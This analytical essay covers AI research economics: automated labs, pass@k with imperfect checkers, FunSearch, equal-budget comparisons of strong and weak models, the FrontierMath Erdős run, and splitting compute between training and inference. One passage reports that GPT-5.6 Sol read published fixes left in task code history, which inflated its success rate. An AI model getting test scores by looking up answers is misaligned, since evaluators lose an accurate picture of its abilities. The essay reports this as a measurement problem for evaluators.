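| Quality | Nobody above the median | Usual mix | All world-class |

They guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 AI copies that match the best human researchers and think 50 times as fast. Given that guess, the step up from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should speed up progress at least 10 times, and Greenblatt's best guess is around 20.

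The argument depends on the two steps being roughly equal. Greenblatt and Lifland allow for crowding by making the first increase in staff only 5-fold and the second 50-fold. They also point out that a week may be worth less than a fiftieth of a year, because people need time to get started.

A more serious difficulty is that the two steps change quality in different ways. SlowCorp loses its best people but keeps the same median, while AutomatedCorp raises everyone to the level of the best. If a few outstanding people make most of the important decisions, losing them could be disastrous, but adding thousands more might help very little.

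Whether the two steps match also depends on how thinking and experiments combine. In Forethought's equation, slowing thinking 50-fold makes research 7 times slower, and speeding it up 50-fold makes research 7 times faster. If progress is instead the harmonic mean of thinking and experiments, as with θ = −1, and the two start out equal, a 50-fold loss of thinking makes research about 25 times slower, but a 50-fold gain less than doubles its speed. Someone can therefore consistently believe that SlowCorp would do far worse than NormalCorp and that AutomatedCorp would do only a little better.

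Greenblatt and Lifland discuss a similar objection, that a wheat harvest fails with a hundred times less water but hardly improves with a hundred times more. They doubt that AI research is like this, because the compute available for it grew more than ten-million-fold in 12 years and the field didn't get stuck. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and whose researchers are only as good as our median ones. The aliens could likewise object that becoming like us would hardly help them, and they would be wrong if we are right that SlowCorp would do badly.

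In a related thought experiment, the world's only computer is a person with an abacus. Economists there who assumed a fixed θ might conclude that modern chips would barely speed up AI research. These arguments make a permanently fixed limit less plausible, since researchers change their methods when they get new resources. They apply less to a single year, because a laboratory can't redesign everything it does in that time.

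Even if the steps match, the argument can't isolate the effect of quality, because speed, numbers and quality all change together. With the exponents from Forethought's worked example, AutomatedCorp's extra speed and staff alone make research 23 times as fast. That is more than Greenblatt's guess of 20 for all three changes combined, so the guess is compatible with a gain from quality only if speed and numbers help less than the equation implies.

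The thought experiment is more useful here if it changes only staff quality. If NormalCorp had its usual 4,000 staff and a full year, but everyone were at the median, the AI 2027 survey implies that it would progress 2.5 times more slowly, since an all-top company is 6.25 times as fast as an all-median one and 2.5 times as fast as a normal one. To match its normal pace, it would need about 85,000 median employees at p = 0.3, or about 18,000 at p = 0.6. If 85,000 still seems too few, that is a reason to use a lower p or a higher q for work of this kind.

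## Using many cheap attempts and a checker

Copies of a model working on a long project have to divide the work and coordinate. They can avoid most of that when they all attempt the same problem and the laboratory keeps one good answer. The laboratory then needs a checker to tell good answers from bad ones. The checker may be a program, a proof assistant, an experiment, another model or a person.

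### The chance that at least one attempt succeeds

If a model solves a problem in a fraction s of its attempts, k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − s)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds, which is also the measure for best-result output, is known as pass@k:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If a strong model succeeds 20% of the time, and a weak one succeeds 4% of the time but uses a tenth as much compute per attempt, ten weak attempts use the same compute as one strong attempt and have about a 34% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.96¹⁰). About 5.5 weak attempts match the strong model's 20% chance, so the weak model is more likely to succeed at any compute budget.

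The laboratory's strong model uses only 3.2 times as much compute per token as its weak one. If the laboratory already has both models and their attempts are equally long, the weak model needs a success rate of about 6.7% per attempt to match a strong model that succeeds 20% of the time. If the laboratory still has to train whichever model it uses, the running-heavy plan allows 32 times as many attempts, so the weak model needs a success rate of only 0.7%.

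### Problems the weak model never solves

These figures hold only if every problem is equally hard. Suppose instead that the weak model has an 8% chance per attempt on half the problems and no chance on the rest, which still averages 4%. Ten weak attempts then solve about 57% of the easier half, or 28% of all the problems, and no number of attempts can solve more than 50%. If the strong model has a 20% chance on every problem, ten strong attempts solve about 89%.

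With the compute for those ten strong attempts, the laboratory could make 100 weak ones. These would solve 98% of the problems if all were equally hard, but only 50% if the weak model could never solve half of them. In that second case, the weak model solves more problems than the strong one with the compute for two strong attempts (41% against 36%), but fewer with the compute for three (46% against 49%). The choice therefore depends more on how many problems the weak model can never solve than on its average success rate.

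Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that pass@k rises towards the share of problems the model can ever solve, and that putting an average success rate into the formula overestimates pass@k whenever problems differ in difficulty. Calculating pass@k for each problem and then averaging avoids this error, and *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* does this in its scaling laws.

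The overestimate can be large. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined a small 2024 model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on 128 competition mathematics problems. Its average success rate was 27% per attempt. If the problems were equally hard, it would have solved 96% of them within ten attempts, but it solved only 61%, because it almost never succeeded on 44 of them. A second small model, Gemma-7B, mostly failed on the same problems, so adding its attempts would not have helped much.

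Testing can't prove that a model will never solve a problem. If the model fails all 32 of 32 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 9% (at 95% confidence). In general, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of failed attempts, when every attempt fails. A laboratory that plans 1,000 attempts per problem therefore learns little from a trial of 32.

A model's prediction of its own success rate is no substitute for testing it. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) describes a computer-administration task that Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, failed in all 32 attempts after predicting an 88% chance of success. The much stronger GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts.

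Further training may reduce the number of unsolvable problems, but the evidence is mixed. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that models without reinforcement learning already produced the correct outputs when given 128 or 1,024 attempts. On that evidence, reinforcement learning mostly makes existing successes more frequent. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), however, found that on one group of tasks that require tools, the trained model was slightly worse with a single attempt but 4 percentage points better with 64. The gap grew with the number of attempts, which suggests that training had made new problems solvable.

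### When the checker accepts wrong answers

So far the checker has made no mistakes. If it accepts every right answer and also a fraction f of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is:

s ÷ (s + (1 − s) × f)

When the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers (f = 5%), about 45% of the weak model's accepted answers are right, against about 83% of the strong model's, because the weak model produces more wrong answers for every right one. To reach 83%, the weak model would need a checker that accepts only 0.8% of wrong answers, about a sixth as many.

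If the laboratory picks at random among the accepted answers, Iyengar's formula gives its exact chance of ending up with a right one. That chance is the share above multiplied by the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer. The table applies the formula to the example.

| Model and checker | Right answers at the cost of one strong attempt | At the cost of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, perfect checker | 20% | 89% |
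| Weak, problems equally hard, perfect checker | 34% | 98% |
| Weak, half the problems unsolvable, perfect checker | 28% | 50% |
| Strong, checker accepts 5% of wrong answers | 20% | 78% |
| Weak, problems equally hard, same 5% | 27% | 45% |
| Weak, half the problems unsolvable, same 5% | 23% | 32% |

The weak model does better in the first column in every case, but in the second column it does better only when the checker is perfect and every problem is solvable. It also gives the laboratory more false results. In the last row, after 100 attempts per problem, the laboratory has accepted a wrong answer as correct on 68% of the problems.

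Using the same f for both models is a simplification. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, Iyengar found that the tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from a very weak model and 31% of those from GPT-4o, presumably because a stronger model's mistakes look more like correct code. In the example, the strong model would lose its accuracy advantage if the checker accepted 30% of its wrong answers.

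More attempts also change which problems the accepted answers come from. Easy problems get accepted answers early, so later ones come from hard problems, where more of the accepted answers are wrong. Suppose f, the share of wrong answers the checker accepts, is 5%. If the checker accepts one attempt in ten on some problem, about 47% of those accepted answers are wrong. If it accepts only one in twenty, the same rate as for wrong answers, they are probably all wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports that when human experts rechecked accepted answers, a larger share were wrong on problems that had needed more attempts.

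A checker that rejects right answers does less harm, because more attempts can make up for it. If it rejects 40% of right answers, the laboratory needs about 1.7 times as many attempts. With only one attempt, no other answer can replace a right one that the checker rejects. In Iyengar's data on software repairs, filtering single attempts with a model-based checker lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

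### Experiments since 2024

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested language models with up to 10,000 attempts per problem on mathematics and programming tasks. On competitive programming, the small Gemma-2B model solved 0.02% of problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On real software repairs, an open model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

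Brown and colleagues also compared Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters at equal inference compute, without counting training compute. The smaller model solved more problems on three mathematics sets, but the larger one was almost always better on competitive programming. The older Pythia models solved none of the same programming problems in 10,000 attempts, which the researchers attribute to a lack of code in the models' training data.

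In the mathematics results, a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right, but selecting the right answer without an answer key worked badly. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The selection methods used majority votes and a scoring model, and the share of problems the best of them got right rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

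A few months later, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) took programs that had passed ordinary tests and ran them against much more thorough ones. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. If a strong model's single attempts are right more often than a weak model's accepted answers, the weak model can't match it with any number of attempts. In the example above, that would happen once the strong model's success rate passed 45%.

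They also counted the harm done by wrong programs. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even if attempts took no compute.

The models in both studies are now old, and much of Iyengar's work reuses their data. Suvarna and colleagues tested newer models, from 2026, on command-line tasks. With 32 attempts, their two 9-billion-parameter models solved 84.0% and 85.0% of one task set, more than GLM-5.2 did with one attempt (72.8%) but less than it did with 32 (92.0%). On a harder set, the better small model with 32 attempts did only about as well as GLM-5.2 with one.

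Choosing among the attempts was again the weak point. Suvarna and colleagues took 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task in the easier set and had different models pick one attempt.

| How the answer was chosen | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| At random | 42.0% |
| By Qwen3.5-9B itself | 54.2% |
| By GLM-5.2 | 64.6% |
| By a perfect checker | 85.0% |
| GLM-5.2 doing the task once itself | 72.8% |

GLM-5.2 did better by attempting the task once than by choosing among 32 attempts from the small model. The study didn't give the two approaches equal budgets, and a checker that ran its own tests might do better than one that only reads a record of the attempt. Even so, the result suggests that the 2024 findings still hold: repeated attempts help weak models a great deal, but only if a good checker can pick out the successful ones.

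Model-based checkers vary widely in accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, cites one with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on a mathematics test. If this means it accepts 33.6% of wrong answers and rejects 16.2% of right ones, only about 9% of the weak model's accepted answers in the example would be right, and 38% of the strong model's. Adding more models as judges may not help, because they make similar mistakes. The review cites a finding that nine leading models used as judges provide about as much information as two independent votes.

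A strict checker can do much better. *QED* (2026) describes a system for proving open problems. Its model-based checker accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts confirmed all 17. With only 17 accepted proofs, the true error rate among them could still be as high as 16%.

### FunSearch

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, shows how far cheap attempts can go when a program does the checking. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. It looks for a short program that constructs a good solution, and works in a loop:

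1. A researcher writes a scoring program and a skeleton of the solution, with one critical part left for the model to improve.
2. The system shows the model two of the better versions found so far and asks for another.
3. The scoring program runs the new version. The system discards versions that fail and stores the rest with their scores.
4. Several separate populations evolve side by side. Every four hours, the system wipes the worse half and restarts each from a good program in a surviving population.

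DeepMind chose a fast model to generate about a million programs, rather than a slower model that wrote better ones. A typical set-up had 15 processes generating programs and 150 ordinary processors scoring them. The search found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions with no three in a line, larger than any such set known before.

The gradual scores explain much of this. Suppose a solution needs five improvements and the model has a 4% chance of finding each one in a given attempt. Finding all five in the same attempt would take about ten million tries on average. If the scoring program gives a higher score for each improvement and the system builds on it, the average falls to about 125. A weak model can then reach solutions it would almost never write in a single attempt.

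Even so, only 4 of 140 runs found the 512-point set. If a whole run counts as one attempt, s is about 2.9%, so a laboratory would need about 24 runs for a 50% chance of success and 103 for a 95% chance.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues say the method works best with a fast scoring program, scores that show partial progress, and a problem with one part that can be isolated. They exclude theorem proving because it is unclear how to score a half-finished proof. A later DeepMind system, AlphaEvolve, combines a fast model with a stronger one.

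### Which research is cheap to check

Even with a perfect checker, the compute used for checking can make the strong model the better choice. Suppose a weak attempt takes 1 unit of compute and succeeds with probability 0.04, a strong attempt takes 10 units and succeeds with probability 0.2, and checking either takes v units. Each success then takes an average of (1 + v) ÷ 0.04 units with the weak model and (10 + v) ÷ 0.2 with the strong one. The strong model is therefore better when a check takes more than 1.25 units, an eighth of the compute for a strong attempt. Having the strong model read every weak attempt would take far more than that.

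The table sorts research tasks roughly from the cheapest to check to the most expensive.

| Task | Checker | Main cost | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Proof assistant | Little computing | The formal statement may not match the question |
| Constructions and algorithms | Scoring program | Seconds to minutes of computing | The score may leave something out |
| Software | Tests | Computing, writing the tests | Untested cases |
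| Design by simulation | Simulator | Minutes to days of computing | The simulation may differ from reality |
| Written proofs and analyses | Experts or models | Hours of expert time | Convincing mistakes |
| Laboratory work | Experiment | Days to months, materials | Noise, too few repetitions |

Making many attempts with a weak model works best for formal proof, provided the model sometimes succeeds. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step, so it rejects wrong proofs of the stated theorem. But *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out that a model may find a correct argument and fail to put it in formal language.

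The proof assistant also can't check whether the theorem was the right one. The AI system Aristotle produced a Lean proof for a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the published problem was vague and his intended meaning unclear, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026). The proof assistant doesn't check whether a result is new either. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports on a project in which AI and then human experts screened 700 conjectures listed as open. The project settled 13, but eight already had solutions in the literature.

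Simulations are a middle case. *Materials science in the era of large language models* describes Eureka, a system in which a model writes the reward functions used to train robots and a simulator scores the results. Such a system can make many attempts if each simulation is short.

Written proofs take much more work to check. For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), about 30 experts reviewed 39 AI solutions to research problems, with two or three referees for each. Ten times as many solutions would have needed roughly 800 to 1,200 reports. The referees found that AI solutions often explained routine steps in great detail but rushed through the hardest ones, which makes mistakes harder to spot. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tries to reduce this work by having one step flag possible errors and another confirm them, so that experts see fewer invalid proofs without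 losing many valid ones.

In laboratory work, testing a candidate usually costs far more than generating one, so the success rate per experiment matters most. If a battery group can test 100 candidate materials and has no way to screen them first, the weak model's suggestions give about 4 successes and the strong model's about 20. Screening with a cheap simulation that accepts every good candidate and 5% of the bad ones would raise these numbers to about 45 and 83. The strong model's advantage would fall from a factor of 5 to 1.8, but the weak model would have to propose about 1,140 candidates to supply the 100 tests, compared with about 420 for the strong one.

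## Testing strong and weak systems at equal cost

A laboratory can give a strong and a weak system the same budget on a sample of its own research tasks and compare what they produce. It can't safely rely on figures from someone else's experiments, because success rates and checking costs differ too much between fields. A system here means everything that affects the result: the model, the harness (the software through which it uses tools), the number of attempts and the checker.

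Testing AI agents needs its own budget, and *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) separates this cost from the cost of using the chosen agent afterwards. It uses data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which shows each agent's accuracy beside its cost (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2025). The 242 HAL runs in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) cost about $46,000, so a laboratory with a small project can afford only a small test.

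### How to run the comparison

1. Draw a random sample of tasks from the real work, including the hard ones. Leave out any task whose solution the models could have learned in training or could look up during the test.
2. Decide in advance what counts as a success, and apply the same standard to both systems.
3. Fix a budget per task, in FLOP or money, and a time limit. Charge failed attempts, checking and experiments to the budget. If the laboratory still has to train one of the models, add a share of that cost too.
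4. Let each system use the budget in the way that suits it best. The weak one might make 20 attempts and the strong one two. Choose these settings on separate tasks.
5. Repeat the test at several budgets, such as $3, $10, $30 and $100 per task, and plot the whole curve for each system.
6. Run each system several times on every task, and compare the two systems task by task.

Comparing systems at only one budget can be misleading. In the earlier example, where the weak model can never solve half the problems, it beats the strong model when the budget covers two attempts by the strong model but loses when it covers three.

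The curve also shows when a mixture would do better than either system alone. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), which argued for controlling cost in agent tests, made this point. Suppose one system solves 40% of tasks at $1 per task and another solves 60% at $5. Sending half the tasks to each at random solves 50% at an average of $3, so a third system that costs $3 per task is worth using only if it solves more than 50%.

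A laboratory with many candidates can drop the poor ones early through successive halving, which means spending the same amount on each candidate, discarding the worse half and repeating. Srinivasan and Menzies tested this by replaying the results of 34 agent runs on software repairs. In 80% of cases, successive halving picked an affordable agent that was statistically indistinguishable from the best affordable one. This cost about $354, compared with $5,400 for testing everything. They assumed that the evaluator knew what each task would cost, and the advantage narrowed without that knowledge.

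### What each omission does to the result

Leaving out failures makes unreliable systems look cheaper than they are. *h1* (2026), a study of automated theorem proving, gives a hypothetical example in which an attempt solves the problem for $1 with probability 0.8, solves it for $100 with probability 0.1, and otherwise fails after spending $100. Successful attempts cost $12 on average, but the cost per success is about $23 when failures are included. Stopping each attempt at $1 and retrying until one succeeds lowers the cost per success to $1.25. The test therefore has to record when each system stops, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends.

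Failed attempts can also cost more than successful ones. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), failed attempts cost 1.27 times as much and took four times as long. Weak systems usually fail more often, so leaving failures out of a cost comparison tends to favour them.

Published accounts often leave out part of the cost. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that an OpenAI model tried about 4,000 problems for the company's October release of mathematical results and used about three hours of compute per solution. If the failures took as long as the successes, the total comes to about 17 hours for each of the 719 remaining manuscripts. *ScienceFlow* (2026) counts an agent's spending on a machine-learning competition only until its first medal-winning result, but a laboratory without a leaderboard wouldn't know that it could stop there.

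Leaving out the cost of checking also favours the weak system, because it makes more attempts. A 95% chance of at least one success takes 29 attempts at a 10% success rate and 149 at 2% (*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance*, 2026). If the weak system has the lower rate and each of its attempts costs a tenth as much as a strong one, it needs about half as much money as the strong system. If each attempt by either system also needs a check that costs a fifth as much as a strong attempt, the weak system needs about 1.3 times as much money as the strong one.

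Errors in cost figures can be larger than the differences between systems. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated costs from token logs and found one published figure 11.7 times too high, apparently because it included cached text (text that a provider stores and reuses at a lower price) twice. Runs of OpenAI's o3 looked five times as expensive as they would have at later prices. Giving every model the same number of tokens, such as the million output tokens per attempt in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), avoids price errors but doesn't equalise compute.

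Testing without hard tasks underestimates the budget needed. On HAL's software repairs, the hardest tasks cost 1.7 times as much per attempt as medium ones, and systems failed them more often. A sample of medium tasks underestimated the cost of the full set by 20%.

With too few tasks, one system can beat the other by chance. When both attempt the same tasks, only the tasks that one solves and the other fails help to tell them apart. If the systems are equally good, each of these tasks is equally likely to favour either one. Five such tasks would all favour the same system 6% of the time, and six would do so 3% of the time, so meeting the usual 5% standard requires at least six. With 48 tasks, that means a gap of at least 12.5 percentage points, and in practice more, because each system usually solves some tasks that the other fails.

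Srinivasan and Menzies found that this problem affects most of HAL. On the software repairs, the leading run cost $171, and they couldn't statistically distinguish it from a $34 run that solved seven fewer of the 48 tasks. The same was true of 27 of the 35 steps from one agent to the next more expensive one on the best accuracy-for-cost curves. These tests were too small to show whether the cheaper agents are as good. On a larger set of 307 programming problems, the differences at all four steps were statistically clear.

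Repeating runs reduces a different source of chance, the variation between runs of the same task. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol once on each of 89 command-line tasks at two levels of reasoning effort. At the higher level, the model solved five tasks it had failed at the lower level but failed eight it had solved. With only one run per task, we can't tell whether the extra effort hurt performance or the difference was due to chance.

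Leaked solutions help whichever system is more likely to find them. Sun and colleagues also used a set of software repair tasks whose code history could contain the published fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and on 75% at very high effort. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at very high effort fell from 77% to 59%. Much of the apparent benefit of more inference compute may therefore have come from looking up answers.

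The measure of success can also mislead. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a test of computer-science research and development, requires a solution to meet every threshold at once. Most runs that scored higher overall than the human reference solution still missed at least one threshold.

### The FrontierMath Erdős run

*FrontierMath Erdős* applies many of these steps to unsolved research problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website of Paul Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures for their interest and difficulty, all open as of August 2026. Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each, with no internet access and a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It accepted only proofs or disproofs that passed a Lean checker.

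A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 solved none.

Astra's attempts ran with a larger budget than intended. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI metered the attempts at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had cost $545 to $572. Epoch AI then recalculated the costs and excluded a third solution, which had cost $405. The correction is imperfect, because Astra had planned its work around a budget tool that showed about $140 left when it had spent $300.

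Two successes in 68 attempts are consistent with a true success rate of about 0.4% to 10% on such problems. A model with no successes could still have a rate of up to about 4%. By the coin-toss test, if the models were equally good, two disagreements would both favour the same model half the time. The benchmark run alone therefore can't show that Astra is better than Sol at problems of this kind.

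Epoch AI also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. The table combines them with the benchmark run.

| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems for over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solved problem. Another 172 attempts on 56 of the unsolved problems solved none of them. Comparing Astra's total of five with Sol's zero would be unfair because Epoch AI reports no extra attempts for the other models.

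The repeats show that Astra's two counted successes, on problems 74 and 126, weren't luck, since it solved them in all ten attempts. Sol tried each problem only once, and a model that solved each half the time would have a 25% chance of failing both. Five more attempts by Sol at each problem would cost at most $3,000. If they all failed, its success rate on each problem would probably be below 39%.

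The run also gave both models the same budget in dollars rather than FLOP. Sol's tokens cost about half as much as Astra's, so $300 bought about twice as many. OpenAI doesn't publish how much compute either model uses per token. If both use the same amount, Astra had about half as much compute as Sol, but if Astra uses four times as much per token, it had about twice as much compute as Sol. The result is useful to a buyer, but it is weak evidence about whether a developer should train a larger model.

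Part of each budget also went to writing proofs in a formal language. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that an 18-page proof of another result on an Erdős problem became 1.2 million lines in Lean.

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the test's 68 problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* gives June 2026 as the latest published training cutoff of any model tested so far, so those models can't have learned the solutions in training. Comparisons that include newer models will have to leave out the problems solved before those models' cutoffs.

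### Many short runs or fewer long ones

Anyone setting a budget limit must also decide when to abandon an attempt and start again. Astra's six solutions to problem 74 cost $159 on average. If Epoch AI had stopped each attempt at $100, two would have succeeded, at about $266 per success. On problem 126, a limit of $150 would have produced no solutions. These figures are rough because the attempts used different set-ups.

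By contrast, in 2024 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested AI agents on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. The best result from many short runs was generally better than the best from fewer long runs of the same total length. The agents soon stopped making progress within a run, whereas human experts made better use of extra time.

Newer models can work productively for longer, but not on every problem. *h1* used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare longer attempts with repeated attempts on six Erdős problems at equal dollar cost, including the cost of failed attempts. Longer attempts could be cheaper, depending on the problem. In *K-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on real scientific requests, runs with more turns tended to score worse for seven of nine models, because a long run usually meant the agent was stuck. A fair test should therefore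 try several stopping points for each system.

### Where the weaker system wins

The clearest equal-compute comparison, though now old, is *The Larger the Better?* (Hassid, Remez and colleagues, 2024). It tested Code Llama models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters on programming problems, using unit tests (small programs that check whether code works) to identify correct answers. One attempt by the 70-billion-parameter model used as much compute as 10.4 attempts by the smallest model, but took as long as 14.2 attempts.

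In the table, the smaller models get the same compute or time as 16 attempts by the largest model. The smaller models' figures are estimates based on published results for nearby numbers of attempts.

| Problems | 70 billion, 16 attempts | 13 billion, equal FLOP | 13 billion, equal time | 7 billion, equal FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short functions) | 87.3% | 90.4% | 92.5% | 90.4% |
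| MBPP (short functions) | 83.7% | 85.4% | 87.6% | 86.0% |
| APPS, introductory | 52.5% | 49.9% | 53.1% | 41.2% |
| APPS, interview | 21.8% | 19.8% | 22.2% | 14.7% |
| APPS, competition | 11.1% | 12.4% | 14.6% | 7.1% |

Both small models win on the short functions. On the harder APPS problems, the smallest model clearly loses. The 13-billion-parameter model wins on the competition problems at equal FLOP and at equal time, but on the introductory and interview problems it wins only at equal time. When the FLOP budget covers just one attempt by the largest model, the 13-billion-parameter model leads on all five problem sets, but it loses its lead on the introductory and interview problems as that budget grows.

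The small models outperformed the larger ones only when tests were used to choose among their programs. Hassid and colleagues also had models rank the smallest model's programs without tests. At the same budget, the top-ranked program was correct less often than a single program from a larger model that always chose its most likely next token.

Most comparisons from 2026 don't give each system the same budget. They show which system gives better value per run, but not what the cheaper one could do if it were allowed to spend as much as the other. In *K-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-priced OpenAI model, reached 93% of the leader's average score at 1.8% of its cost, which makes it a good choice for large numbers of routine requests. For the price of one run by the leader, a laboratory could run Luna about 55 times on the same request, but the extra runs would help only if someone could recognise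 the best answer.

How models rank can depend on how reliable they need to be. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks and included the cost of failed attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per successful attempt, and GPT-6 Astra came eighth. When a task counted only if all 20 attempts succeeded, Astra came second and Sol third. The first ranking is more relevant to a laboratory that can discard failures, and the second to one that runs an unsupervised analysis pipeline.

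A low price per token may not make a run cheap, because some weaker models need many more steps. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test on unfamiliar code, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 32.5 with a median of 160 steps, while GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7 with 33. If each step used the same number of tokens, a tenfold advantage in price per token would shrink to about twofold per run. But the top scorer, Claude Opus 5.5, also took 160 steps, so step counts can't replace measured costs. On computer-use tasks, *cua-speedrun* (2026) found no model with freely downloadable parameters among the best choices for either cost or time.

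Experiments further reduce the weak model's cost advantage when they cost the same for both systems. If a machine-learning run needs $2 of chip time, and the models' tokens cost $1 and $10, the totals are $3 and $12, so the strong system costs four times as much per run instead of ten.

Good comparisons on machine-learning research are expensive. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) followed much of the procedure, with nine prediction tasks newer than the model's training data, a fixed two-hour budget and ten repeats. The study took over a thousand runs with GPT-5-mini, an inexpensive model. Repeating it with a leading model would have cost tens of thousands of dollars, so the researchers didn't compare the two models.

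## Splitting a fixed budget between training and running

One of the laboratory's two plans spends 91% of the budget on training and the other spends 9%, but the laboratory could also choose any split in between. If the exchange rate c is 1, the two plans produce the same amount, and an even split would produce three times as much as either.

### A formula for output

Epoch AI derives a formula for output from two assumptions. The first is linear returns, meaning that doubling the inference compute for a given model doubles output, because the developer can run twice as many copies. The second is a constant exchange rate between training and inference compute, meaning that the developer can always divide training compute by x and keep output the same by multiplying inference compute by x^c, where c is constant.

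Take a model that used T units of compute in training and runs on I units. With a constant exchange rate, the developer could cut training to a single unit, which means dividing it by T, and make up for the loss by multiplying inference by T^c. The replacement would run on I × T^c units. Linear returns make its output proportional to that amount, and the original model's output is the same, so:

output ∝ I × T^c

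At the best split, one more FLOP is equally useful in either place. Raising inference by 1% raises output by 1%, and raising training by 1% raises output by about c%. Per FLOP, the gains are therefore proportional to 1/I and c/T. They are equal when T = c × I, which gives:

training share of the budget = c ÷ (1 + c)

Among the earlier estimates of c from single tasks, the range of 0.66 to 1.16 from reasoning models implies spending 40% to 54% of the budget on training, and the older range of 1 to 2 implies 50% to 67%.

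Research rarely speeds up in proportion to the number of copies, but this alone doesn't change the best split. If the pace of research is (I × T^c)^0.3, or any other function that always rises with I × T^c, the split that maximizes I × T^c also gives the fastest research. *AIRA_2* uses the same step to divide a budget between agents and hours. Its predicted score flattens as it nears 100, but this doesn't change the best division, because the score still rises whenever the quantity inside the formula does. Diminishing returns that affect only inference, however, do change the best split.

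### The case for roughly equal spending

In Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* (2024), Ege Erdil uses the trade between training and inference to explain an apparent coincidence, that a year of inference at OpenAI took about as much compute as training a model. The two amounts could easily have differed by a factor of a hundred. He starts from a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers at the time trained models on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and a training token takes three times as much compute as an inference token, so training a model took about as much compute as generating 30 trillion tokens.

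Erdil's explanation is that a developer that spends very unequal amounts of compute on training and inference can reduce the total without losing anything. Suppose it spends 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOP) on training and 100 on inference, and c is 1. It can use ten times as much compute for training and a tenth as much for inference, and its users will notice no difference. Its total falls from 101 zettaFLOP to 20.

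The same reasoning works when c isn't 1. With c = 2 and a budget of 300 zettaFLOP, an even split gives 150 each to training and inference. Increasing training by 26% then allows a 37% cut in inference, which lowers the total to about 283. If the developer starts with 200 for training and 100 for inference, the same change raises the total to about 315, and no other trade between the two brings it below 300. Training's share of the budget is then two thirds, which matches c ÷ (1 + c). Erdil looks for the least compute that reaches a given performance, while the laboratory wants the most output from a given budget, but both problems have the same optimal split.

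One side would take ten times as much compute as the other only if c were below 0.1 or above 10, far outside the estimates Erdil had. His argument also depends only on the exchange rate near the split the developer has chosen, so the trade doesn't have to work over a wide range.

Erdil thinks the conclusion is most likely to fail if a developer can't take the trade any further. The developer might have used every known method of reducing the compute needed to run its model and still find that inference takes most of its compute. He also mentions some smaller complications: reading from memory may slow inference more than training, later compute tends to be cheaper than compute bought up front, and developers can't predict exactly how much their customers will use a model.

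### Why a larger budget can more than pay for itself

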